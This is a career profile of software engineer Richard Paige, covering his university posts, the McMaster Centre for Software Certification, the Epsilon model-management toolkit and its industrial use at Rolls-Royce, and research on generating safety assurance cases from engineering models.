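# Richard Paige: career and research in software modelling and safety certification

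## Education, university posts and the McMaster Centre for Software Certification

Richard Paige is a professor of software engineering at McMaster University in Hamilton, Canada, where he chairs the Department of Computing and Software. Before that he spent more than seventeen years at the University of York in England. He works on descriptions of software that tools can process automatically, and on evidence-based arguments that software is safe enough to use. He has done nearly all of this work with colleagues and students at the two universities. From 2020 he directed the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert), which researches how to establish that the software in a car, a reactor or a medical device is fit for its job.

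### Basic concepts

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as an engine controller or a radiation therapy machine. Before such a system goes into use, a regulator or an independent body often has to certify it, which means formally judging that it meets the required standards.

In some cars, software rather than a hydraulic line carries the driver's command to the brakes. The manufacturer of such a car might want to claim that the braking software is acceptably safe. That claim is too broad to check directly, so engineers break it into subclaims. One might be that the brakes engage within a tenth of a second of the driver pressing the pedal, supported by timing measurements from a test track and an analysis of the slowest path through the code. Another might be that the car still stops if a pedal sensor fails, supported by tests in which engineers deliberately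 disconnect sensors. The engineers also have to argue that the subclaims are enough. These two are not, because neither rules out the brakes engaging on a motorway when nobody has touched the pedal.

An assurance case consists of a top claim, subclaims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Many draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which links claims, argument strategies, context and evidence.

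In this field, a model is a structured description of a system that software tools can read, check and convert. A model of a braking system might list the sensors, the controller, the dangerous failures and the requirement that guards against each failure. A metamodel defines which elements and links a given kind of model may contain. If the metamodel specifies that every dangerous failure must be linked to at least one requirement, a tool can report any failure in the model that lacks such a link. Model-driven engineering means developing software mainly by writing models and generating code, documents or analyses from them. The University of York's Automated Software Engineering Research Group compares this with building bridges and aircraft, where engineers design and analyse several models before construction starts.

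### Education and university posts

Paige earned an honours degree in computer science and mathematics at McMaster in 1992, according to McMaster University's *Dr. Richard Paige*, followed by a master's degree in 1994 and a doctorate in 1997 at the University of Toronto. *Richard Paige*, his homepage at York, lists Eric Hehner as his doctoral supervisor. His first academic post was an assistant professorship at York University in Toronto, from June 1997 to June 2001.

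In July 2001 Paige moved directly from York University in Canada to the University of York in England. From here on, "York" means the English university.

Paige started at the University of York as a lecturer and became a senior lecturer in 2007 and Professor of Enterprise Systems in 2009. York's *Richard Paige* page also lists him as deputy head of department for research from 2015 to 2018. In January 2019 he moved to McMaster University as a full professor. He kept a part-time post at York until 2020 and became an honorary professor there in 2021. It is slightly unclear whether he still holds the honorary post, since McMaster dates it from 2021 to 2025, while York gives no end date and still includes him among its associate staff.

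### High-integrity and enterprise systems at York

The University of York's High Integrity Systems Research Group, which developed GSN, uses "high-integrity systems" to mean safety-critical software and the methods for assuring it.

In *Multimodel-driven software engineering for evolving enterprise systems*, Paige, Calinescu and colleagues (2013) use "enterprise systems" to mean systems in healthcare, transport, e-government and defence that their owners must regularly extend with new components. The label is misleading because it usually suggests payroll and stock control. Stakeholders care about different aspects of such a system, so engineers end up with several interdependent models of it. A hospital system could easily be both an enterprise system and a safety-critical one.

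Paige led the model-driven engineering research in the University of York's High Integrity Systems Engineering group. In 2009 the department set up an Enterprise Systems group to develop this research, according to the university's *Environment template (REF5)*, part of its submission to the UK's 2014 national assessment of research. REF's *Research groups (RG)*, from the same assessment, lists the two groups separately. By then the new group had the equivalent of 4.2 full-time academics, 13 doctoral students and 7 engineering doctorate students, and had published more than 100 papers since January 2008. It also maintained Epsilon, a toolkit for automated work on models.

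The Enterprise Systems name is no longer used. The group's old web address now leads to the page of the University of York's *Automated Software Engineering Research Group*, which looks like its successor. Dimitris Kolovos, Paige's former doctoral student, leads that group, and Paige is an honorary visiting professor in it. Paige is not a current member of the High Integrity group.

His early years at York nonetheless brought him into contact with aerospace and defence companies that have to get software certified. From 2002 to 2006 he led the "Model-Based Systems Engineering" strand of the High-Integrity Real-Time Systems partnership. Real-time systems must respond within fixed time limits, as the brakes must in the example above. According to Paige, the UK's engineering research council, trade department and defence ministry funded the partnership, and BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and the defence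 technology company QinetiQ took part. University of York's *Collaborators* lists Malcolm Wallace, Alek Radjenovic and Philippa Conmy as researchers he supervised on it.

In 2005 he also worked with QinetiQ on a comparison of mathematical proof and testing under DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. If a company offers a proof where a standard expects tests, someone has to argue that the proof serves the same purpose. Paige and his co-authors published work on such "technology substitution arguments" for safety standards the same year, and it won several prizes.

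### The limits of reductionist engineering

By the end of that decade, Paige was a co-investigator on the UK's Large-Scale Complex IT Systems initiative, which dealt with systems that no single organisation designs. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011; in print 2012) sets out the reasoning behind the initiative. Paige was one of the paper's eight authors.

They start from the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and around $800 billion of market value vanished. Some shares that had traded at tens of dollars sold for one cent, and others for over $100,000. Most of the loss reversed minutes later. The official inquiry traced the trigger to one unusually urgent sale of $4.1 billion of futures, whose effects spread as trading programs reacted to it and to each other. The failure came from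 the way the programs interacted and didn't require a bug in any of them, since each did roughly what its owner wanted.

The paper calls such an arrangement a coalition of systems, meaning independently owned systems that work together, sometimes reluctantly, because it suits all of them. Nobody designs a coalition as a whole. Members can change without notice to the others, and they may be competitors.

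The argument then depends on a distinction between two sources of difficulty. Epistemic complexity comes from ignorance, because the system has more parts and links than engineers can track without better tools. Inherent complexity comes from relationships that change while the system runs. The paper's example is trust. Component A at first checks everything component B sends it, checks less as B proves reliable, and then checks more strictly than ever after B fails once. The pair's behaviour therefore depends on its history, which no study of A and B before they go into service will reveal.

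Conventional software engineering, the authors argue, is good at the first kind of difficulty and poor at the second, because it is reductionist: it treats a system as the sum of its parts, so that engineers can divide it up, build the parts and join them. They find three assumptions underneath this approach:

- The owner of a system controls its development. In a coalition no owner has that authority.
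- People make decisions rationally and on technical grounds. In large organisations politics and saving face often count for more.
- There is a definable problem with clear boundaries. In practice both shift as circumstances and stakeholders change.

For coalitions, they hold, these assumptions are never true.

The Flash Crash is a good example of the first point, but Sommerville and colleagues' other main example fits less well. The UK abandoned a project to automate health records after ten years, at an estimated cost of 5 to 10 billion dollars, and they present this as a typical failure of current methods. But the government funded the project and could in principle have imposed decisions, so it is weak evidence about the absence of a controller. The project may illustrate the politics and the shifting requirements, but they do not analyse it closely enough to show which of these caused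 the failure, or whether ordinary bad management would explain it equally well.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than the phrase "existing software engineering is not good enough" might suggest. The paper acknowledges that current methods are very effective where one organisation controls everything and relationships are fairly stable. It calls for more formal analysis and modelling to deal with epistemic complexity, and lists ten research problems for the rest, including how to simulate coalitions, spot warning signs and design for recovery when failure is unavoidable.

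The eighth problem is certification. The paper notes that certifying some safety-critical systems may already cost more than developing them. It describes certification in its current form as "almost certainly impossible" for coalitions, since their members may alter the system after a regulator has approved it. It calls for incremental certification, which would let the approval evolve with the system, and cites work from 2010 by Xiaocheng Ge, Paige and John McDermid that explores this approach. It also predicts that the test for certification will change, because a coalition has no definitive specification to be correct against. Engineers would have to estimate the probability that the coalition keeps essential properties such as safety.

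Paige ran the teaching side of this programme, directing York's engineering doctorate centre in large-scale complex IT systems from 2009 to 2013. An engineering doctorate (EngD) has the standing of a PhD, but the student works on an industrial problem and spends much of the time inside a company. Students also take courses in subjects such as socio-technical systems and may submit a portfolio instead of a single thesis. The centre sent students into companies because universities cannot reproduce the complexity of real systems and few academics have experience of them. In its 2014 submission, the University of York counted 36 students in the centre, all with an industrial co-supervisor.

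### The founding and purpose of McSCert

The McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert), which Paige joined in Canada, came out of a concrete problem involving the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's biography *Alan Wassyng*, last updated in June 2022, credits Wassyng with founding the centre in 2009 with his McMaster colleagues Tom Maibaum and Mark Lawford.

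Wassyng had been a consultant to Ontario Hydro, the utility that built the Darlington Nuclear Generating Station. Darlington's shutdown system was the utility's first digital one, and the station needed a licence before it could operate. Wassyng led one of the teams that converted the shutdown code into function tables, which set out what the code does under each condition on its inputs. Reviewers can compare these tables with the requirements far more easily than raw code. Verification with these tables was essential to getting the licence. He then helped develop a new method for building safety-critical software at the utility. Its engineers used the method to redesign the shutdown systems and were still using a slightly modified version as of 2022.

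Lawford came to Darlington later, directly after a Toronto doctorate in systems control. In *Mark Lawford*, he describes working there as a contractor from March 1997 to July 1998 on the formal verification of the shutdown system's trip computer software. He shared a company award for helping to automate the checks, and joined McMaster in August 1998. Maibaum, now professor emeritus, brought a background in theory. He works on formal specification, which means stating mathematically what software must do, and held a senior Canada Research Chair in the foundations of software engineering.

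McSCert's mandate is to develop tools and methods for safe, secure and dependable software, pass them on to companies and regulators, and train graduate students. It objects to the usual way of certifying critical products, in which certifiers look at the process and check whether the developers planned, reviewed, tested and documented as a standard requires. A careful process makes faults less likely, but a team can follow every step and still ship a pacemaker with a dangerous bug. The centre therefore also wants evidence from the product itself, meaning the code and its accompanying documents and models. Darlington is the obvious precedent, because the function tables came from the code.

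Process still matters, and the centre claims only that it cannot guarantee safety on its own. Product evidence also has gaps, because tests cover only a sample of situations and a proof is only as good as the requirements it starts from. The centre therefore focuses its research on which kinds of evidence are sufficient and how different kinds can combine into an argument for safety. An assurance case has to answer the same questions. McSCert overstates one part of its case when it asserts that developers have few regulations or guidelines to direct them. Aviation software has had DO-178B for decades, and carmakers' suppliers work to ISO 26262, which the centre's own page mentions as part of the expertise of Vera Pantelic, one of its senior engineers.

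Wassyng, one of McSCert's founders, also helped to start the Software Certification Consortium in 2007. One of its first projects was a public challenge to specify, design and build a pacemaker with formal methods, starting from an informal requirements document that the manufacturer Boston Scientific supplied. McSCert's partners have included Ontario Power Generation, General Motors, Stellantis and Arrayus, which makes a focused ultrasound machine for surgery without incisions.

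### Directors and current posts

Wassyng was McSCert's first director. Lawford also held the post before Paige, who took over in 2020. Paige is no longer director, although his career list at McMaster still gives the dates as "2020-present".

Paige was on research leave throughout 2025, which explains why McSCert named Lawford as acting director that October while still calling Paige the current director. McMaster University's *Dr. Richard Paige* still included the directorship among his titles in December 2025. By August 2026 the university listed him only as professor, Joseph Ip Distinguished Engineering Professor and department chair, and its *Dr. Mark Lawford* listed Lawford as director, without the word "acting". Lawford also called himself current director on his homepage in June 2026, but this is weaker evidence because much of the page dates from about 2016 and the line could be left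 over from his earlier term. It seems most likely that Paige directed the centre from 2020, with Lawford standing in during 2025, and that Lawford formally took over between December 2025 and August 2026.

Sources disagree on when Paige became department chair. The University of York dates it to 2025. Sunshine List Stats' *Richard Paige*, which republishes Ontario's official disclosure of public-sector jobs, lists him as associate chair and professor in 2023 and adds "Department Chair" for 2024. The disclosure is an annual record from the employer, so a 2024 start seems more likely, even if it means that his year of leave began soon after he took the job.

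McCann (2021), in *Spring 2021 McMaster Engineering Faculty Appointments*, announced the distinguished professorship as a five-year appointment from 1 July 2021, which would have ended on 30 June 2026. McMaster University still listed the title on his profile in August 2026. The appointment may have been renewed, but the profile could be out of date, since its career list still showed him as director of McSCert.

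## Model management and the Epsilon toolkit

Much of Paige's modelling research at York went into Epsilon, an open-source family of languages for checking, converting and updating models. Dimitris Kolovos created and still leads it.

### Three kinds of work on a model

A model conforms to its metamodel if it follows the metamodel's rules about elements and links, much as a sentence follows a grammar. Some requirements are too complicated for a metamodel to express. In *Distributed model validation with Epsilon*, Madani, Kolovos and Paige (2021) give the example of models of whole software projects, where the presence of one file may have to agree with a particular line of code elsewhere.

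In model-driven engineering the code and documents come out of the models, so a mistake in a model spreads. Model management is the automated work of querying, checking, comparing, merging, transforming and updating models. It includes three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- Validation reads a model and reports the elements that break a rule. It leaves the model as it was.
- Model-to-model transformation reads one model and builds another, usually under a different metamodel. A design might become a simulation, for example.
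- Model-to-text transformation produces source code, a report or a web page. Plain text has no metamodel, so other tools can't query the result as a model unless something parses it first.

### How Epsilon is built

Epsilon is built on the Epsilon Object Language (EOL). EOL has the variables, loops and assignments of an ordinary programming language, plus compact ways of searching a model that come from the Object Constraint Language (OCL), the usual language for writing rules about models. Unlike OCL, EOL can change a model as well as query it.

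The other languages embed EOL and add structure for their own tasks. In the Epsilon Validation Language (EVL), a programmer writes a constraint for a type of element and the engine applies it to every element of that type. The transformation language (ETL) has rules for what to create from each source element, and the merging language (EML) has rules for combining elements from several models. The generation language (EGL) produces text from a model. Flock updates existing models after their metamodel changes.

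Because the languages share a base, users who can navigate a model in one can do so in all of them, and can reuse the same helper operations. The languages also reach models through a common connectivity layer, so Epsilon's developers need to write only one driver for each modelling technology. With eight languages and five technologies, they write thirteen pieces of software instead of forty. One script can also read a design model and a spreadsheet together.

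### A small example

Suppose a braking system has four components: a pedal sensor, a controller, an actuator and a wheel-speed sensor. (The example is invented.) The metamodel allows a component to have any number of safety requirements, including none. An engineer who wants at least one for each component could write this in EVL:

```
context Component {
  constraint HasSafetyRequirement {
    check : self.requirements.size() > 0
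    message : self.name + " has no safety requirement"
  }
}
```

Epsilon collects the four components and runs the check on each, with `self` referring to the component being checked. Three pass, and the fourth fails with the message "Wheel-speed sensor has no safety requirement". The engineer adds the missing requirement and runs the check again.

An ETL rule then turns every requirement into a test in a separate test-plan model. Finally an EGL template writes one table row for each test:

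| Component | Safety requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal sensor | R1: signal a pedal press within 10 ms | T1 |
| Controller | R2: command braking within 50 ms of the signal | T2 |
| Actuator | R3: never brake without a command | T3 |
| Wheel-speed sensor | R4: report a lost reading within 20 ms | T4 |

Without the check, the table would have had three rows and no sign of a gap. But the check establishes only that each component has a requirement, not that it is the right one.

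### Who did what

According to *Epsilon*, a University of York case study of the toolkit's impact, Kolovos started Epsilon in 2004 under the supervision of Paige and Fiona Polack, a senior lecturer at York until 2017. EOL and the merging language followed in 2006, and the transformation and generation languages in 2008. In 2006 the project also joined the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software, and in 2012 it became one of the foundation's top-level projects.

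Louis Rose was first author of the papers that introduced EGL in 2008 and Flock in 2010, with Kolovos, Paige and Polack as co-authors. A later journal article on Flock appeared in 2014, the year the case study gives for the language. Paige was first author of a 2009 paper on the framework for designing such languages, and he is the fourth author of the Epsilon book, which Kolovos, Rose and colleagues (2018) last updated in July 2018. So Paige supervised the project early on and contributed to its design and publications, but Kolovos deserves the main credit for the software.

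The 2006 paper on merging models, by Kolovos, Paige and Polack, won the ten-year most influential paper award at MoDELS 2016, the field's leading conference. A paper on connecting Epsilon to a commercial tool won a best paper award there in 2017. It is unclear which paper won the 2010 MoDELS award, as the case study does not name it.

### Connecting Epsilon to a commercial tool

The 2017 paper dealt with a mismatch between researchers, who mostly build on open-source modelling tools, and large companies, which tend to buy commercial ones. Rolls-Royce had used diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design, to define its engine-control software for over 15 years, and kept its models in the commercial tool PTC Integrity Modeller. Its engineers checked the models with Visual Basic scripts, which took specialist knowledge to write and didn't work with other tools.

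Epsilon could work on the models once they were exported to a standard file format, but each small change meant exporting the whole model again, the export lost diagram layouts, and engineers sharing a server could end up checking an old version. *Bridging proprietary modelling and open-source model management tools* (Zolotas, Hoyos Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the prize-winning paper, describes a driver that lets Epsilon read and change the live model directly. Paige was one of the eight authors, three of whom worked at Rolls-Royce.

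They wrote the same ten rules in EVL and in Visual Basic and timed both on 19 models. Three were real Rolls-Royce engine models, the largest with 116,251 elements. On that model, Visual Basic took 80 seconds and Epsilon took 713. Without caching, Epsilon took 2,243 seconds. It spent over 90% of its running time passing requests between Java, in which it is written, and the PTC tool's Windows interface.

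One cache stored property values, which could go stale. If a script removed a class from a package, the package's list of contents would be correct, but the class would still appear to belong to the package. The authors therefore consider that cache safe only for scripts that don't change the model.

In return, the rules were shorter, at 119 lines compared with 200. The Rolls-Royce engineers could use several Epsilon languages after a few days of private study and wrote complicated scripts after a one-day workshop. This is encouraging, but it is anecdotal evidence from motivated collaborators, with no controlled comparison.

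The most interesting result for safety work is a small discrepancy. The Visual Basic checks found 12,901 rule violations and the Epsilon checks found 12,887. The 14 extra violations concerned names that began with a space or a symbol such as "<", which have no upper or lower case and which the two languages treated differently. The difference was harmless here, but the authors warn that in a certified process, a company that rewrites its checks in a new language could change what they catch without noticing.

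Rolls-Royce engineers had been rebuilding their activity diagrams by hand in Simulink, a simulation tool, to test them. The bridge also let Zolotas and colleagues write a transformation that built the Simulink model automatically, and a script that took test inputs from an Excel sheet, ran the simulation and marked each row as passed or failed. They tried this approach on a real Rolls-Royce model. They think such bridges suit jobs where speed matters little, such as overnight runs, and that the greatest benefit is getting several tools to exchange information.

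### Making validation faster

Speed was a wider problem for Epsilon, since models can have millions of elements and its validation engine checked them one at a time. Sina Madani worked on this problem at York with Kolovos and Paige. Validation suits parallel execution because it only reads the model, so one check seldom depends on another.

The engine had many internal records that several threads might try to write to at once. In *Parallel Model Validation with Epsilon*, Madani, Kolovos and Paige (2018) mostly solved this by giving each thread its own copy and merging the copies at the end. They tested the new engine on models of Java programs, using 31 rules for detecting common coding faults. On a model of about four million elements, using four threads cut the time from roughly two and a half hours to 50 minutes.

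Madani and colleagues report that a compiled version of OCL did the same job in 22 seconds, over 400 times faster than the original engine. They point out that users of compiled OCL had to embed their rules in the metamodel and regenerate code after every change, and that EVL has more features and works with more kinds of model. These are real advantages, but a threefold speedup looks modest next to that of compiled OCL.

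The 2021 study spread the work over many computers. Each one loads the whole model and all the rules, and builds the same list of checks in the same order. The coordinating computer then sends only two numbers, the start and end of a batch in the list, and the others send back the failures. With 88 computers, a run that had taken more than six hours and 20 minutes took 68 seconds, a speedup of about 340 times. In a test of a single rule with 26 computers using one core each, the speedup was 24.5 times, close to the theoretical limit of 26. With all six cores in use, it rose to 122.

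The headline figures come from a test to which the authors had added a deliberately inefficient rule. It searched almost the entire model for every import statement and took about 99% of the running time. Without that rule, spreading the work over 16 extra computers was less than a second faster than using a single 16-core machine for a model with four million elements, and slower for one million. The timings also exclude loading the model, which took about 35 seconds for four million elements, longer than the checks themselves.

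The 340-fold gain is relative to Epsilon's own sequential engine. The results with the slow rule include no timing for compiled OCL, so a faster engine on one desktop might have done about as well as 88 computers. On the ordinary rules, compiled OCL was only twice as fast as the sequential engine and slower than the parallel one, so its advantage seems to depend heavily on the rules.

Validation sped up much less for Simulink models, running only 2.4 times faster with 15 extra computers. Each computer had to repeat a setup step of about 40 seconds and ended up fetching nearly all of the model through Simulink's slow interface. The authors suggest dividing up the model as well as the work, which would also help with models too big for one computer's memory.

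### The engine-control workbench at Rolls-Royce

Rolls-Royce later built its own modelling tool, CaMCOA Studio, from Epsilon and other open-source software. *Model-Based Development of Engine Control Systems* (Cooper, de la Vega et al., 2021), which Paige and Kolovos co-authored, presented the tool at MoDELS 2021. The plan was to use it for the software of all future Rolls-Royce engine control and monitoring systems. The University of York's *Model-Based Development of Aircraft Engine Control Systems* describes the partnership behind it, which ran from 2018 to 2021 and placed a York associate inside the company.

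Engineers use the tool to specify, for instance, that a temperature component reads a voltage from a particular converter and scales it into degrees. They previously wrote these specifications as textual requirements. An ETL transformation now turns the specification into a Simulink design, and templates generate C code for the underlying platform.

*Advancing Domain-Specific High-Integrity Model-Based Tools* (Ali, Kolovos and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this went. It is a follow-up by staff of York and Rolls-Royce, and Paige had no part in it. By then the tool had over 50 users and two production engine products relied on it. The authors think building it compared favourably with customising commercial tools, but they give no figures.

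The team admits that the tool grew out of a research prototype and that its developers hadn't fully considered the aerospace guidance on certification. At first a single file held the specification, the software design and the electronics. The team had to split it into three models because reviewers need to assess these parts separately, so that a change to one doesn't undermine the evidence already collected for another. Developers had also put too much of the program's logic into the code-generation templates, where it was hard to trace to anything in a model. The team now keeps such logic out of the templates and has built an analyser that links each piece of generated code to the model element it came from. In 2024 the analyser was an aid to human review, and the engine software was still on its way to certification.

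Changing the metamodel took a lot of work. It changed 43 times after the team introduced automatic migration in 2021, while Simulink went through two versions in the same period. Each change needed a Flock script to update the users' models. Some scripts worked alone but failed as part of a series, because they called code that later changes had altered. Diagrams also often broke. The team added automatic tests and trained about five engineers to write migrations. Even so, Ali and colleagues believe they could not have deployed the tool quickly on live projects without Flock.

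The tool was also slow in places. Generating the Simulink design could take tens of minutes, mostly because of Simulink's interface, a bottleneck similar to the one Zolotas and colleagues had found with PTC. Validation and code generation took several minutes until a profiler showed that one function was searching the whole model every time it ran, and they now take about one minute. Ali and colleagues conclude that most delays came from inefficient scripts and from crossing tool boundaries, and rarely from Epsilon or the other frameworks.

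### Other users and Epsilon today

Rolls-Royce is the best-documented user. Most claims about the others go back to the impact case study, which York wrote about itself for the UK's 2021 research assessment and which therefore had every reason to be favourable. Its evidence varies in quality:

- BAE Systems used Epsilon to check specifications of military data links. Its engineers described this in a joint paper with Kolovos, Paige and others, and estimated a tenfold gain in productivity.
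- Leonardo, an aerospace company, used it to produce software for aircraft systems and estimated savings of £200,000 a year.
- Codebots and Blackbelt, two software firms, built commercial products on it. The evidence is a set of interviews by a consultancy that York had commissioned.

These are the companies' own estimates and opinions, but they describe actual work. Rolls-Royce's figure of £2.5 million a year is weaker evidence because it was a forecast of what CaMCOA Studio could save once deployed, and Epsilon is only one part of that tool. The case study and the University of York's *Eclipse Epsilon* name NASA, Siemens and Raytheon but don't describe how they use Epsilon. Someone there may have used it once or may depend on it daily.

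Epsilon was still in active development in 2025. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Epsilon 2.6* reports that version 2.6 added remote debugging, and its *Recent Releases* lists version 2.8 among software from early 2025. Kolovos and Antonio García-Domínguez led a second York partnership with Rolls-Royce, planned for 2022 to 2025, to move CaMCOA Studio into the web browser so that several engineers could edit a model at once. An early trial went slowly because the web framework they tried had little documentation, its updates kept breaking their code, and they had to rebuild features that came ready-made in the desktop version.

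## Building assurance cases from engineering models

Engineers usually write an assurance case by hand, as a separate document that refers to the design, the tests and the hazard analysis, so it does not update when the design changes. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2022) point out that a design change can force engineers to re-evaluate old claims, and that a new hazard may require a new claim. If the maker of the braking system described earlier switched to a slower pedal sensor, the claim that the brakes engage within a tenth of a second would still rest on measurements of the old sensor. Nothing in the diagram would show that those measurements no longer apply.

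This sort of damage is hard to spot. According to research cited by Kokaly (2017), engineers find it easier to work out how a change affects code than how it affects requirements, specifications and test cases. Paige and his co-authors have worked on safety arguments since the mid-2000s, first on what the arguments must contain and later on how to generate them from models.

### Replacing tests with proof

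The aircraft software standard DO-178B relied mostly on testing, which is expensive. In *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards* (2005), Galloway, Paige and colleagues looked at how a company could justify using a cheaper technique instead. They wrote a reusable template for the argument and filled it in for CLawZ, a set of proof tools that translates a Simulink design into the mathematical notation Z so that engineers can prove that the code complies with the design.

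A company that drops a test in favour of a proof has to work out what the test would have caught and show that something else will catch it. The rigour of the proof is not enough, because a test runs the compiled program, often on the real processor, and can expose a compiler fault that a proof about the source code would miss.

The standard's successor, DO-178C, moved in this direction. It was released in late 2011 and allows formal verification to replace some forms of testing, according to *Testing or Formal Verification*. The industry had started the revision in 2005, the year the paper came out, so the paper probably didn't prompt it.

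### Developing the software and its argument together

Agile teams build software in short cycles with little documentation, so their methods are a poor fit for certification, which depends on it. In *Towards Agile Engineering of High-Integrity Systems*, Paige, Charalambous and colleagues tried an agile process in a pilot study and proposed ways to deal with problems of communication, scale and complexity.

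A safety argument covers the whole system, which an agile team doesn't have until the end. For example, if the first version of a braking system simply applies the brakes, the argument might claim that they stay on while the driver presses the pedal. Adding anti-lock braking in the second version would undermine that claim, because it briefly releases the brakes to stop the wheels skidding. *An Iterative Approach for Development of Safety-Critical Software and Safety Arguments* (Ge, Paige and McDermid, 2010) presents a method for developing the argument in steps alongside the software, with only as much design beforehand as the safety objectives need.

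A year later, Paige, Galloway and colleagues (2011) asked in *High-integrity agile processes for the development of safety critical software* whether an agile process could produce certification evidence as well as the product. They recommended changes to the process and ran an experiment with the adapted version.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a pilot study, a proof-of-concept example and an experiment meant only to show that the approach was plausible. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that industry had little experience of using agile methods for safety-critical software. Revising the argument by hand in every cycle is also a lot of work.

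Paige returned to the cost of aerospace software in SECT-AIR ("Software Engineering Costs and Timescales - Aerospace Initiative for Reduction"). His dblp publication list, *Richard F. Paige*, includes a six-page 2017 paper on the project. His co-authors included Kolovos, McDermid and Stuart Hutchesson, who also worked on the bridge between Epsilon and PTC's modelling tool. The list has no later paper under the project's name, so it is unclear whether SECT-AIR reduced costs or timescales.

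### Filling in an argument from design models

An argument pattern is a reusable template for an assurance case, with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers normally fill in the blanks by hand. In 2015, Hawkins, Habli, Kolovos, Paige and Tim Kelly automated this step in *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*.

Their example is a controller that encrypts messages between two networks. It has to encrypt the content of each message but leave the header readable so that the receiving network can deliver the message. One component, called crypto, must encrypt everything it sends. Another, called bypass, must let through only valid headers. If both work correctly, and the components can interact only along the defined paths, no unencrypted content gets out, even if nobody trusts the rest of the software.

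The method works as follows:

1. Engineers write the argument pattern as a model. One of its claims is "{trusted software component X} enforces its local policy", where the braces mark a blank.
2. They describe the design in AADL, a language for system architectures.
3. They link each kind of blank to the kind of design element that can fill it. These links make up the "weaving model".
4. A program written in EOL, Epsilon's base language, finds each blank, follows the link, fetches the matching elements from the design and writes out the completed argument.

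The pattern requires one such claim for each trusted component, here crypto and bypass. If the engineers add a third trusted component, they can rerun the program to get a third claim.

Other patterns need several models at once. An argument about how a component fails might take the component's name from the architecture, its possible errors from an error model and their effects from a failure analysis. The failures in the analysis have to match the errors in the error model. Engineers tend to know about such links without writing them down, but they have to record them in the weaving model.

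Hawkins and colleagues targeted what people in the field call "cartoon arguments", which follow a familiar pattern but contain too little about the actual system. Their program cannot fill in details that the models lack, so it leaves those blanks empty and an analyst can see that they need attention.

But filling in a pattern's blanks doesn't provide evidence that the resulting claim is true. The program can establish that the design contains a component called crypto, and it can write the claim that crypto enforces its policy. More detailed arguments lower in the assurance case have to show whether it does, and the authors had separate patterns for those. They expected people to keep writing the patterns, since this takes experience of what makes systems unsafe. Their evaluation showed that the method was feasible, and they left its performance on large industrial systems to later research.

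### How Workflow+ works

Workflow+ derives the argument from the engineering work, whereas the weaving method starts with an argument and fills in the details. *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (Diskin, Annable and colleagues, 2019) introduced Workflow+ at McMaster. Wassyng and Lawford were co-authors, but Paige was not, though he joined them on most of the later papers.

A Workflow+ metamodel describes the work a team must do to make a system safe. It contains processes, such as identifying hazards, and the data each process uses and produces. It also contains reviews, and constraints that the finished work has to satisfy. Experts write it before development begins, drawing on a standard such as ISO 26262 or on company procedures. As the work proceeds, the team records it in an instance of the metamodel. *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software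 Updates* (Annable, Lawford and colleagues, 2024) describes the metamodel as the plan and the instance as the execution. The recorded data can be in models, spreadsheets or Simulink files.

The metamodel relies mainly on two kinds of constraint. Structural constraints specify what must be present, such as exactly one severity rating for every hazardous event. Validity constraints concern the result of a review, such as whether a reviewer has approved that rating. The metamodel also links each output to the inputs it came from, which explains the "plus" in the name.

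Diskin and colleagues compared this with GSN and concluded that GSN "does not fulfil its promises", partly because it leaves the data behind an argument mostly implicit. *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, which Paige wrote with Annable, Bayzat and others, adds that GSN shows how engineers divide a claim into subclaims but not why the evidence supports it, and that this gap can create false confidence.

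The complaint about data is fair, since a GSN diagram might mention "all hazards" in three places without any link between them. But it is partly a complaint about how people use GSN, because the weaving method had already connected GSN arguments to design models. Annable and colleagues accepted that such connections were possible and expected Workflow+ to scale better, but they didn't test whether it did.

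### One claim from model to argument

ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as a hazard combined with a driving situation, such as the brakes engaging on a motorway when nobody has touched the pedal. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control the car. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the rest of the development must be.

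Annable and colleagues use this risk assessment as their main example. With invented ratings for the brake, the severity part looks like this:

| The metamodel requires | The team records | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one severity rating for each event | S3, the highest | The event has a severity rating |
| A reviewer's approval of the rating | Approved | The rating is valid |
| Both of the above | Both hold | The severity is correct |

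The team does the same for exposure and controllability. If it gives those the highest ratings too, the table in the standard yields ASIL D, the strictest level. Software can do this lookup, so nobody has to review each result once someone has established that the lookup works. The metamodel then combines the claims that the three ratings are correct and that the lookup is reliable into a higher claim that the event's ASIL is correct.

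All these claims are in the metamodel before the team has rated anything, so generating the argument for a particular car mostly means checking whether the constraints hold in the instance. If the reviewer hasn't approved the severity rating, that constraint fails, and so does every claim that depends on it. *Generating Assurance Cases Using Workflow+ Models* (Annable, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basis for generating assurance cases this way.

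### Complete arguments with weak evidence

The claim in the last row of the table, that the rating is correct, doesn't follow from the recorded facts. They show only that a rating exists and that a reviewer approved it, and the reviewer could be wrong. Annable and colleagues maintain that such claims follow from the logical composition of constraints and so don't need the explanation that a GSN diagram would include. This seems too strong, because confidence in the rating also depends on how good the reviewers are. An argument can therefore pass every check in the tool even if a reviewer approved a wrong rating.

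Hazard lists have the same problem, but worse. Paige, Polack and colleagues (2022), in *Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models*, describe a metamodel in which a reviewer must set an attribute called "NoHazardMissing" to true. They acknowledge that nobody can know that it is true. Checklists and brainstorming help, but "we cannot prove a negative", and every safety case is limited to the hazards that somebody identified.

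They suggest that the safety case should state each source of uncertainty and what the team did about it. If human review is subjective, the case should say so and describe the detailed guidance or multiple reviewers used to reduce the effect. They separate epistemic uncertainty, which more information could resolve, from aleatory uncertainty, which always remains. The practical advice is sound, although it is slightly odd that they class missing hazards as aleatory, since the term normally refers to random variation and an overlooked hazard is a gap in knowledge.

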